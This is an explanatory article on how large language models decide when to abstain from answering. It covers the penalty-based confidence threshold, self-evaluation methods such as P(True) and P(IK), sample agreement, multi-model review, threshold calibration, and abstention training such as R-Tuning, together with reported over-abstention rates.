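# Abstention by large language models: refusing to answer when uncertain

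## What abstention is, and when it beats guessing

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. When a user asks a question that the model cannot answer from what it has learned, it can produce a plausible answer anyway, or it can abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT said the letters can mean several things and offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common. Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said that it did not know or asked where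 the user had seen the letters. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines it as refusing to answer a query and treats it as a matter of degree. A model abstains fully when it gives no answer, and partially when it mixes refusal and answer, such as when it says it doesn't know and then guesses. Ignoring the question or answering a different one does not count as abstention.

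The survey distinguishes three grounds for abstaining. First, the query may be unanswerable, either because it omits something, as "What causes the symptoms?" omits which symptoms, or because nobody can know the answer, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. Second, the model may lack the knowledge. For example, it may have learned too little about Christoph Schlingensief to give his occupation. Third, an answer may conflict with human values, because it would endanger someone or because the question treats the model as a person ("Can you promise to keep my secrets?"). In the formal version, a system gives a score between 0 and 1 on each of the three grounds. It abstains fully if any score is 0, answers if all are 1, and otherwise combines the scores in whatever way its designer has chosen.

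The concern here is the second ground, missing knowledge. It overlaps with the first, since a model that answers a question about 2050 is also unlikely to be right. But Wen and colleagues warn that a model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether a question has an answer.

### The threshold

Abstaining has a price, because the guess might have been right. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and takes away L points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct gains 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. On average, then, answering scores

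p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining scores 0 for certain. Answering is better when the expression above is greater than 0, which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, and so to

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

L is the penalty for a wrong answer, and t is the confidence threshold below which the model should abstain. If L = 1, an answer with a probability p = 0.6 of being correct scores 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 on average, so the model should answer. If L = 3, the same answer scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain even though p hasn't changed.

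| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for answering at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Solving the formula for L gives L = t/(1 − t). Someone who wants answers only when the model is at least 90% sure is therefore treating a wrong answer as nine times as bad as a correct answer is good.

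Abstention is much older than language models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces classifiers that can decline to classify back to work by C. K. Chow and Martin Hellman in 1970. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule, an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, so the classifier should predict only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. This is the same threshold with t = 1 − c. The paper adds that at c = 0.2, the decision depends only on whether the probability is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same choice. A system's confidence therefore only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, which is easier than estimating the probability exactly.

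How large L should be depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. Scoring abstention as 0 is also a convention. Abstaining may be worth much more than 0 when a human expert can take over the declined cases, an arrangement Hendrickx and colleagues discuss.

The first row of the table describes ordinary accuracy grading, which counts correct answers and treats an abstention like an error. With L = 0 the threshold is 0, and abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the model might hold. As long as the list of plausible answers is finite and contains a correct one, some answer has a nonzero chance of being correct. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Most influential benchmarks grade this way.

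Two results in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) show how much the choice of L can matter. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, but with L = 1 it would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. Both scores are worse than the zero a model would get by abstaining on every question. This rescoring is only illustrative, since a model told of the penalty might have answered less often.

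### Measuring the exchange

An invented example shows the trade-off between making fewer errors and giving more answers. A model faces 100 questions. It is 90% confident in its answers to 40 of them, 60% confident for another 30, and 20% confident for the last 30. If it answered everything, it would get 36, 18 and 6 right in the three groups. Its confidence matches its success rate in each group, which is called calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

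| Policy | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 70 | 54 | 16 | 77% | 54 | 38 | 6 |
| Threshold 0.75 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% | 36 | 32 | 24 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Coverage is the share of questions answered. In this example, coverage falls from 100% to 70% and then 40% as the threshold rises, while accuracy on answered questions climbs from 60% to 90%. The best policy at each penalty matches the formula: answering everything at L = 0, using a threshold of 0.5 at L = 1, and using a threshold of 0.75 at L = 3.

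Over-abstention is declining a question that the model would have answered correctly. At the 0.75 threshold, the model declines 24 of the 60 questions it would have answered correctly, or 40%. Abstaining at this threshold is still the right policy with a penalty of 3 points per error, because the model cannot identify which 18 of the 30 middling questions it would get right, and the 12 errors among them would lose 36 points.

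Suppose the model is overconfident and assigns 80% confidence to its answers in the middle group. At a threshold of 0.75 it answers those questions too, and its score at L = 3 drops from 24 to 6. But calibration alone is not enough. A model that assigned 60% confidence to all 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated, since 60 of them are right, yet it could not separate the questions it knows from the ones it does not. At L = 1 it would answer everything and score 20, while the better-informed model scores 38. At L = 3 it would abstain on every question.

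The model in the bottom row of the table always abstains, so it makes no errors but is useless. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) starts from this observation and examines how many questions a program can answer if it must never be wrong. For some families of yes-or-no questions, there is a hard limit. One such family is whether a consistent formal theory to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies proves a given statement. No program that always halts can say "yes" to everything the theory proves and "no" to everything it refutes, even if it may abstain on the rest. Its "yes" answers would give a computable way to separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians have known since the 1950s that none exists. A program could search for a proof and a refutation side by side, but on a statement that has neither, it would search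 forever instead of abstaining. The result concerns the worst case in formal domains and doesn't estimate how often a chatbot gets facts such as birthdays wrong.

### Why pretrained models guess

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom did the work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining alone leads to guessing, even if the text contains no errors.

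Kalai and colleagues begin by turning the model into a classifier. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so they label a statement valid if its probability exceeds a cutoff (one divided by the number of possible errors) and invalid otherwise. They measure the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and randomly chosen false ones. They prove that the rate at which the model generates false statements is at least about twice this error rate, less some corrections. The classifier does well where truth follows a pattern, as in spelling, so the bound there is low. But birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones unless the model has seen it.

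For facts of the second sort, the theorem takes a form that depends on how often each fact appears. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration, as explained below. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on roughly 20% of birthday facts or more. The corrections are small only with plenty of data. For birthdays, 2/E is about half a percentage point. The third term is also about half a point with a billion examples, but nearly 12 points with a million.

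Facts seen only once matter because their share of the training data can be used to estimate how much the data has missed entirely, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up next will be new to the model. A model that imitates its training text will state a date about as often as the text does, and for an unseen birthday the date will almost always be wrong.

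The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The training text contains no falsehoods, and users' questions come from the same distribution as the questions in that text. Each question has a single correct answer, which is random, independent of the other answers, and can be written in only one way. "I don't know" may appear in the training text and always counts as valid. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when the training text contains errors or users' questions come from a different distribution, but the theorem does not cover those cases.

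The remaining term, δ, covers the responses to which the model gives a probability above the cutoff. It is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling those probabilities. Calibration here therefore means agreement with the text, whereas in the example of the 100 questions it meant agreement between confidence and correctness. A model with a large δ can avoid hallucinating, as one that answered "I don't know" to everything would.

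Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on small, controlled models. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which is why a hallucination rate well below 100% is compatible with the bound. They also fine-tuned small neural language models on invented biographies. In one of these, they deliberately miscalibrated the model by repeating 5% of the examples late in training, which cut hallucination by roughly 40%. These results support the theory, but they come from tidy synthetic facts and models far smaller than a commercial chatbot.

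The bound also does not account for every hallucination. Models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though such references tend to appear many times in training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how a neural network stores these details.

All of this concerns pretrained models. The earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a calculator and a database of fixed questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI concludes more generally that hallucination is avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That is compatible with Imamura's theorem, which limits how much a system can answer without error but allows it to abstain. In practice, the effect of post-training depends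 partly on incentives. Kalai and colleagues found that models abstain more when the question states a higher reward for abstaining.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) accepts that abstaining helps but argues that the task still fails, since the user gets no answer and the model still lacks the knowledge. It favors supplying that knowledge, for instance through web search. The objection seems right, but searches can fail too, and some questions have no answer to find. In both cases the model still has to recognize that it lacks the answer, and more knowledge can make this harder. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply answer "I don't know," while one that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

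## Estimating whether the model knows the answer

The threshold rule needs an estimate of p, the probability that an answer is correct. The probabilities a language model gives to words do not provide this estimate directly, because each applies to a particular wording. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability of a single answer. Researchers have therefore tried asking the model to judge its answer, training it to predict its own success, comparing its repeated answers to the same question, and asking other models.

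A confidence estimate can be badly calibrated, or it can fail to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Halving every confidence score would make well-calibrated estimates too low but leave the AUROC unchanged.

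### Asking the model about its own answer

Two early methods come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, studied four pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

They first gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The model only has to predict a letter, so it doesn't matter that the same answer can be worded in different ways. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated, even on questions written to exploit common misconceptions.

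The first method, P(True), turns any question into a multiple-choice one. The model answers the question, then is asked in a second prompt whether its proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". In a stronger version, the second prompt also lists several answers the model produced. For example, if the question is who was the third US president, the list might contain James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson, and the model is then asked whether "James Monroe" is right. The list helped more on tasks with short answers than on programming and worked mathematics.

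Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming, and Lambada, a test of filling in a missing word in a story. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this gap widened with model size.

Calibration was much weaker when the prompt contained no examples from the same task. P(True) then tended to be near 50%, and a threshold of 50% would have accepted almost every arithmetic answer. Adding twenty examples from the task improved calibration more than the ranking of answers. The models were also worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model rates its own errors as plausible.

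Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with "none of the above", which a model might use to abstain. Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and adding examples did not help.

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, found a better use for the "none of the above" option. They showed a model up to four of its own answers plus this option, required it to select one of the answers, and used the probability of "none of the above" only to lower its confidence. This raised AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons and barely changed accuracy.

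Plain P(True) did moderately well in the same study. Its AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across three question sets and two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Ministral-3-3B. On two of the sets, Ministral-3-3B ranked its answers better than GPT-4.1 did, although GPT-4.1 was far more accurate. This differs from the 2022 trend, but that trend came from a single family of pretrained models. A stronger model's remaining errors may also be harder to detect.

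### Predicting success from the question alone

The second method, P(IK), short for "I know", estimates, before the model has proposed an answer, whether it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model that produces a probability instead of a word. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and checked them. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". This trained the output to predict the share of sampled answers that would be correct.

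The share of a model's answers that are correct does not always measure what it knows. The researcher Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three quarters of the time if it picked a number at random.

The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model. This AUROC measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model answered correctly in more than half of its samples from all other questions.

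| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. After training on trivia alone, it ranked questions in other tasks better than chance, but its probabilities there were often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low. On Lambada it gave low values to everything, so a system using an ordinary threshold would have declined many questions the model could answer. On arithmetic, it ranked questions well without any arithmetic training, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Their mean squared error was 0.194, not far below the 0.25 that a constant guess of 50% would give. Training on arithmetic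 reduced the error to 0.042.

P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. This sensitivity is useful for a system that searches before answering, though incorrect hints on mathematics problems partly misled the model.

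Transfer to new tasks is still a problem. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct, on seven datasets. Simple probes worked well on the kind of question they were trained on, and a few hundred labelled examples gave most of the benefit. Performance dropped on other datasets, especially when the type of task changed. It dropped less for probes that used compact summaries, such as the highest word probabilities, than for probes that used the raw activations.

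A system can also ask the model for a numerical estimate of its chance of success. Kadavath and colleagues tried training the model to state this chance in words, and saw no major gains in early experiments. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate each chance. The estimates averaged 62%, but the observed success rate was 10%. Choosing problems by their estimated chance favors overestimates, which probably widened the gap. Even so, the size of the error suggests that a strong model's stated confidence on research problems needs checking before anyone sets an abstention threshold on it.

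### Self-knowledge or difficulty

Kadavath and colleagues raised the possibility that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model rather than what a particular model knows. To test this, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on those that only B did. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. P(IK) therefore partly reflected what each model knew, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

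Later work has mostly found that models have only a small advantage in predicting their own correctness. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two models of about 70 billion parameters to predict their own correctness and each other's. Using the stronger model as the predictor mattered more than using the model that had given the answer.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, explain why self-knowledge is hard to detect. Pairs of their models, mostly of 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on one model could predict the other's success fairly well. On questions where only one model was right, probes on a model's own activations did about 5% better than probes on the other model's for factual questions, and no better for mathematics.

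A good estimate of a question's difficulty is often enough to decide when to abstain. It is not enough for obscure facts that one model has learned and another has not, and these are also the cases where models show self-knowledge. The results also suggest that another model can often judge an answer about as well as the model that gave it.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A different approach is to ask the same question many times and check whether the answers agree. A model should give varying dates if it is guessing at a stranger's birthday, and the same date each time if it knows the birthday. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by estimating the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how spread out they are. Entropy helped separate known from unknown trivia, but it worked less well on programming tasks as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs.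 A later measure, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning before measuring the spread.

Agreement can also come from a repeated mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, with 50 answers per question, on graduate-level multiple-choice questions and competition mathematics. Agreement always correlated positively with the correctness of the majority answer, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. Part of the agreement reflected the position of the options rather than their content.

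*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an experiment in which semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.88 when a model's wrong answers to a question varied between attempts. When all the answers agreed and were wrong, the AUROC was 0.46, which is worse than chance.

Varying the prompt may expose some repeated errors. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes a system that prompts a model once directly and once in steps, and abstains if the answers differ in meaning. Both answers come from the same model, so they may share an error. Ding compared agreement, P(True) and confidence stated in words on only 50 questions and found no clear winner.

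### Asking other models

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, doubted that a model can reliably review its own answers, since it may hallucinate in the review or favor its first answer. They also objected that the stronger existing methods need a held-out set, and that a threshold or detector fitted to one subject may not work in another. For instance, a model fine-tuned to abstain declined every question on one task because most of the held-out questions were too hard for it. They proposed two procedures that need no held-out set.

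In COOPERATE, several reviewers comment on the model's answer, and a judge model uses their comments to decide whether to accept the answer. The reviewers can be other models, or the same model can play each reviewer after writing a background passage from the viewpoint of a different field.

COMPETE tests whether a model keeps its answer when shown support for a different one. Other models write alternative answers, each with a supporting passage. The original model then answers the question again for each alternative, with that alternative's passage in its prompt. If its answer changes in most of the trials, the system abstains.

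Feng and colleagues compared these procedures with 11 earlier methods, including word probabilities, probes, self-review and agreement between samples. They used three models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT) and four tasks: MMLU, multi-step knowledge puzzles, commonsense reasoning and identifying propaganda techniques. One of the new procedures had the highest accuracy on answered questions in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task. They also report that abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the system rightly answered or rightly abstained, improved by up to 19.3% over the strongest earlier method.

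Their results for ChatGPT on MMLU show that a method can achieve high accuracy on the questions it answers while answering far fewer of them. COMPETE reached 94.7% accuracy on answered questions, compared with 77.4% for a threshold on the model's word probabilities (token probabilities). But its effective reliability was lower, at 0.306 compared with 0.421. Effective reliability is correct minus wrong answers, divided by all questions, which equals the average score at L = 1.

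These two figures are enough to recover coverage. With coverage c and accuracy on answered questions a, the correct answers make up ca of all questions and the wrong ones c(1 − a). Effective reliability is therefore c(2a − 1), which gives

c = effective reliability / (2a − 1).

For COMPETE, c = 0.306/0.894, or about 34%. For token probabilities, c = 0.421/0.548, or about 77%. The number of declined questions that ChatGPT would have answered correctly can then be calculated from abstain accuracy, which is 0.602 for COMPETE and 0.715 for token probabilities. The table gives the results per 100 questions, with scores calculated before rounding.

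| Method | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Declined, would have been correct | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 71 | 29 | 0 | 41 | −18 |
| Token probabilities | 77 | 59 | 17 | 11 | 42 | 7 |
| COMPETE | 34 | 32 | 2 | 38 | 31 | 27 |

COMPETE avoids nearly all the errors, but it declines more questions that ChatGPT would have got right than it answers. A passage arguing for a false answer can evidently change a correct answer. At L = 1, COMPETE scores ten points less than answering everything, and token probabilities barely improve on it, but at L = 3, COMPETE is well ahead.

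Both procedures require extra model calls, and reviewers may share the original model's mistakes. In an exploratory check, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Feng and colleagues also found that, on questions about elections in 2023, the methods tended to abstain less for Africa and Asia than for other regions. The models should have declined these questions because their training data ended too early.

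An abstention can also trigger a search. When COMPETE resulted in an abstention, Feng and colleagues retrieved a document, had Mistral-7B try again, and applied COMPETE a second time. This reduced the error rate by 21% to 57%.

### Setting the threshold

Most confidence estimates need a threshold fitted to data. For token probabilities, Feng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the fewest mistakes on a held-out set, counting a declined correct answer and an accepted wrong answer equally. This weighting is right at L = 1, where each mistake loses one point compared with the better choice. At L = 3, an accepted wrong answer should count three times as much as a declined correct one. The table's comparison at L = 3 therefore favors COMPETE, since a threshold chosen for that penalty could have given token probabilities a higher score.

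This method needs confidence scores that rank answers well, but the scores don't have to be calibrated. A threshold that does well on a small held-out set by chance may do worse on new data.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add a safety margin. A user chooses α, the highest acceptable error rate among answered questions, and δ, the acceptable chance that the procedure returns a threshold that breaks this limit. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the n held-out questions that the system would answer and the w answers among them that are wrong. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. The simpler of its two bounds is

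w/n + √(ln(1/γ)/(2n)),

where γ is the chance that the bound is too low. With K candidate thresholds, γ = δ/K, so that the chance of any bound failing is at most δ. The method selects the threshold that answers the most questions while keeping the bound at or below α. If none qualifies, it returns no threshold.

Suppose there is one candidate threshold, δ is 5%, and 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but the simple bound is 6.9%, which is too high for a limit of 5%. The second bound, calculated exactly from the binomial distribution, is about 4%, which is within the limit. With 6 errors in only 200 answers, the simple bound rises to 11.7%.

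The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the held-out set and that the model does not change, so it may not hold for a new subject or after a model update. It also covers only the average error rate over answered questions. In the earlier example of 100 questions, answering everything with at least 60% confidence gave an error rate of 23%, which satisfies a limit of 25%, even though the best policy at L = 3 declined the 60% answers.

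In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou measured confidence by semantic entropy. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 16.8% of all questions. With a limit of 5% and the exact bound, it answered 66% of them with an error rate of 4.4%. For the weaker Vicuna-7B, the method found no threshold at that limit in any of 100 random splits of the data. The theorem's guarantee does not fully apply to these results because the experiments searched more thresholds than it covers and did not divide δ among them.

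*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) identifies directions in the internal activations of two small models that affect how often they abstain. Adding these directions to the activations makes abstention more frequent, and subtracting them makes it less frequent.

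## Training a model to say "I don't know"

Most of the methods so far leave the answering model unchanged and decide afterwards whether to use its answer. Developers can also train the model itself to abstain, though ordinary training discourages this. During instruction tuning, a stage of post-training, a model learns from example questions with correct answers, and some of those answers are facts it did not learn in pretraining. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) argues that such examples teach a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. A model is also unlikely to write "I don't know" if that response never appears in its training examples.

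Zhang and colleagues label each training example according to whether the model already answers the question correctly. Suppose the question is which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. If the model correctly answers Bulgaria, the training example consists of the question, the answer "Bulgaria", a follow-up asking whether the model is sure, and the words "I am sure". If the model gives any other answer, the example is the same but ends with "I am unsure". They then fine-tune the model on all the examples. In use, the model answers a question and then completes the sentence "I am", and a system can treat "unsure" as an abstention.

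The correct answer appears in both cases, so R-Tuning still trains the model on facts it did not know, but attaches a warning to them.

A second version replaces the answers the model doesn't know with one of 16 phrases, such as "The answer is unknown". The model then abstains directly, but it loses the chance to learn from the correct answers. Some of the phrases are also false. One tuned model was asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died and replied that it is impossible to know, although he is known to have died in Paris.

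A third version sorts the questions without checking the model's answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the method calculates the entropy

u = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of the samples that gave answer j. If the samples split 5/3/2 among three answers, u = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03. Ten identical answers give 0. The method marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as "unsure" and the other half as "sure", however much the model knows. If a model knows 90 answers out of 100, at least 40 of those 90 get the wrong label. The training examples still need correct answers, so this version avoids labels only in the sorting step.

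Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on MMLU and ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. They trained the models on half of each dataset's subject areas and held out the rest to test them on new domains. They scored the models by average precision, which means ranking the answers by confidence, calculating the accuracy from the top of the list down to each correct answer, and averaging those accuracies. If three ranked answers are right, wrong and right, the score is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 83%.

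| Test | Model | Ordinary tuning | R-Tuning | R-Tuning, sorted by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained domains | LLaMA-7B | 93.32 | 93.64 | 94.39 |
| ParaRel, trained domains | LLaMA-13B | 94.00 | 94.44 | 95.39 |
| ParaRel, new domains | LLaMA-7B | 78.08 | 74.61 | 76.44 |
| ParaRel, new domains | LLaMA-13B | 64.12 | 77.30 | 80.87 |
| MMLU, trained domains | LLaMA-7B | 58.16 | 59.05 | 64.69 |
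| MMLU, trained domains | LLaMA-13B | 51.93 | 68.87 | 66.00 |
| MMLU, new domains | LLaMA-7B | 66.38 | 68.69 | 67.70 |
| MMLU, new domains | LLaMA-13B | 67.38 | 77.41 | 72.66 |

R-Tuning beat ordinary tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, counting the 3-billion-parameter model, but many of the gains were small, and the large ones came from LLaMA-13B. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so a higher score does not prove that the model has become better at recognizing its errors.

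### Whether abstention transfers to new tasks

Zhang and colleagues describe abstention as a general skill that carries over to tasks outside the training data. They trained models on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval-QA, where R-Tuning raised average precision from 75.73 to 80.36 for LLaMA-13B and from 76.22 to 77.17 for LLaMA-7B. But HaluEval-QA supplies a passage of relevant facts with each question, so the test partly measures reading comprehension and is weaker evidence of whether a model knows what it has memorized.

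The R-Tuning paper reports that R-Tuning models declined to answer 87% to 99% of the questions in three unanswerable sets, which included questions about an invented animal called the Leogoteo. Models with ordinary tuning declined 1% to 35%. None of these sets contained answerable questions, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%.

Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found that training a model to abstain can transfer poorly to new data. They fine-tuned a model on one dataset, replacing its wrong answers with an apology for lacking knowledge, and tested it on another. Abstain accuracy was as much as 33.8% lower than when they trained and tested on the same dataset.

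The two experiments test different things. Zhang and colleagues used several training datasets, kept the correct answers in the examples, and measured how well confidence ranked the answers. Feng and colleagues used one dataset, removed the answers, and measured the final decision to answer or abstain. Both findings could be right, because a model can rank answers well on a new task while its cutoff is in the wrong place, as P(IK), the trained prediction of success, did on arithmetic. Feng and colleagues' test is more relevant to a system that relies on the model's own decision to abstain.

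### Over-abstention after tuning

The replacement version of R-Tuning shows the problem with the cutoff. On ParaRel's new domains, the original LLaMA-13B was right on 34 of every hundred questions. The tuned model answered 30 of every hundred, and the original was right on 69% of those, or about 21. The tuned model therefore declined about 14 of the 34 questions that the original got right, or 40%. The same calculation for all three models gives the following rates of over-abstention.

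| Model | Trained domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 12% | 37% |
| LLaMA-7B | 16% | 49% |
| LLaMA-13B | 17% | 40% |

A model can have low coverage without over-abstaining. On MMLU's trained domains, the tuned LLaMA-7B answered fewer than 10% of the questions. The original model had been right on only 27% of them, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so declining most of them was reasonable. Even on the questions it answered, the tuned model was right only 46% of the time, which loses points at L = 1.

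Retrieved documents can make over-abstention worse. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen and LLaMA models on questions accompanied by search results. When all the documents were irrelevant, the models often declined questions that they could answer correctly without any documents. The replacement version of R-Tuning increased this over-abstention, plausibly because its training examples contain no documents, so the model never learns to ignore irrelevant ones and answer from its own knowledge.

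Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by putting both relevant and irrelevant documents into the training prompts. The model learned to answer if either its own knowledge or the documents contained the answer, and to abstain otherwise. Better abstention did not always improve calibration or overall accuracy, so the team also designed a system that compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents, then chooses between the two answers or abstains.

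Preference training addresses over-abstention more directly. It uses pairs of responses to the same question and trains the model to make the better one more likely. The answer is better than "I don't know" only if the model knows it. Another remedy is low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, limiting how far the training can change the model's other behavior. Both methods still depend on correctly identifying what the model knows.

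Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, object that training on refusals may teach a model to recognize familiar kinds of unanswerable question without teaching it to judge its own reasoning. They instead trained models to compare two solutions to a mathematics problem and explain which was more trustworthy. They measured abstention by F1, which combines how often the model's abstentions were justified with how often it abstained when it should have. With no instruction to abstain, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 66.0, compared with 64.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 61.6 after preference training. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning is small, but the training included no examples of abstention.

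### Rewarding abstention, and how training can collapse

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The grader can use the scoring rule from the first section, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. Nobody has to decide in advance which questions the model knows the answers to. TruthRL, a prominent method of this kind, uses L = 1 by default.

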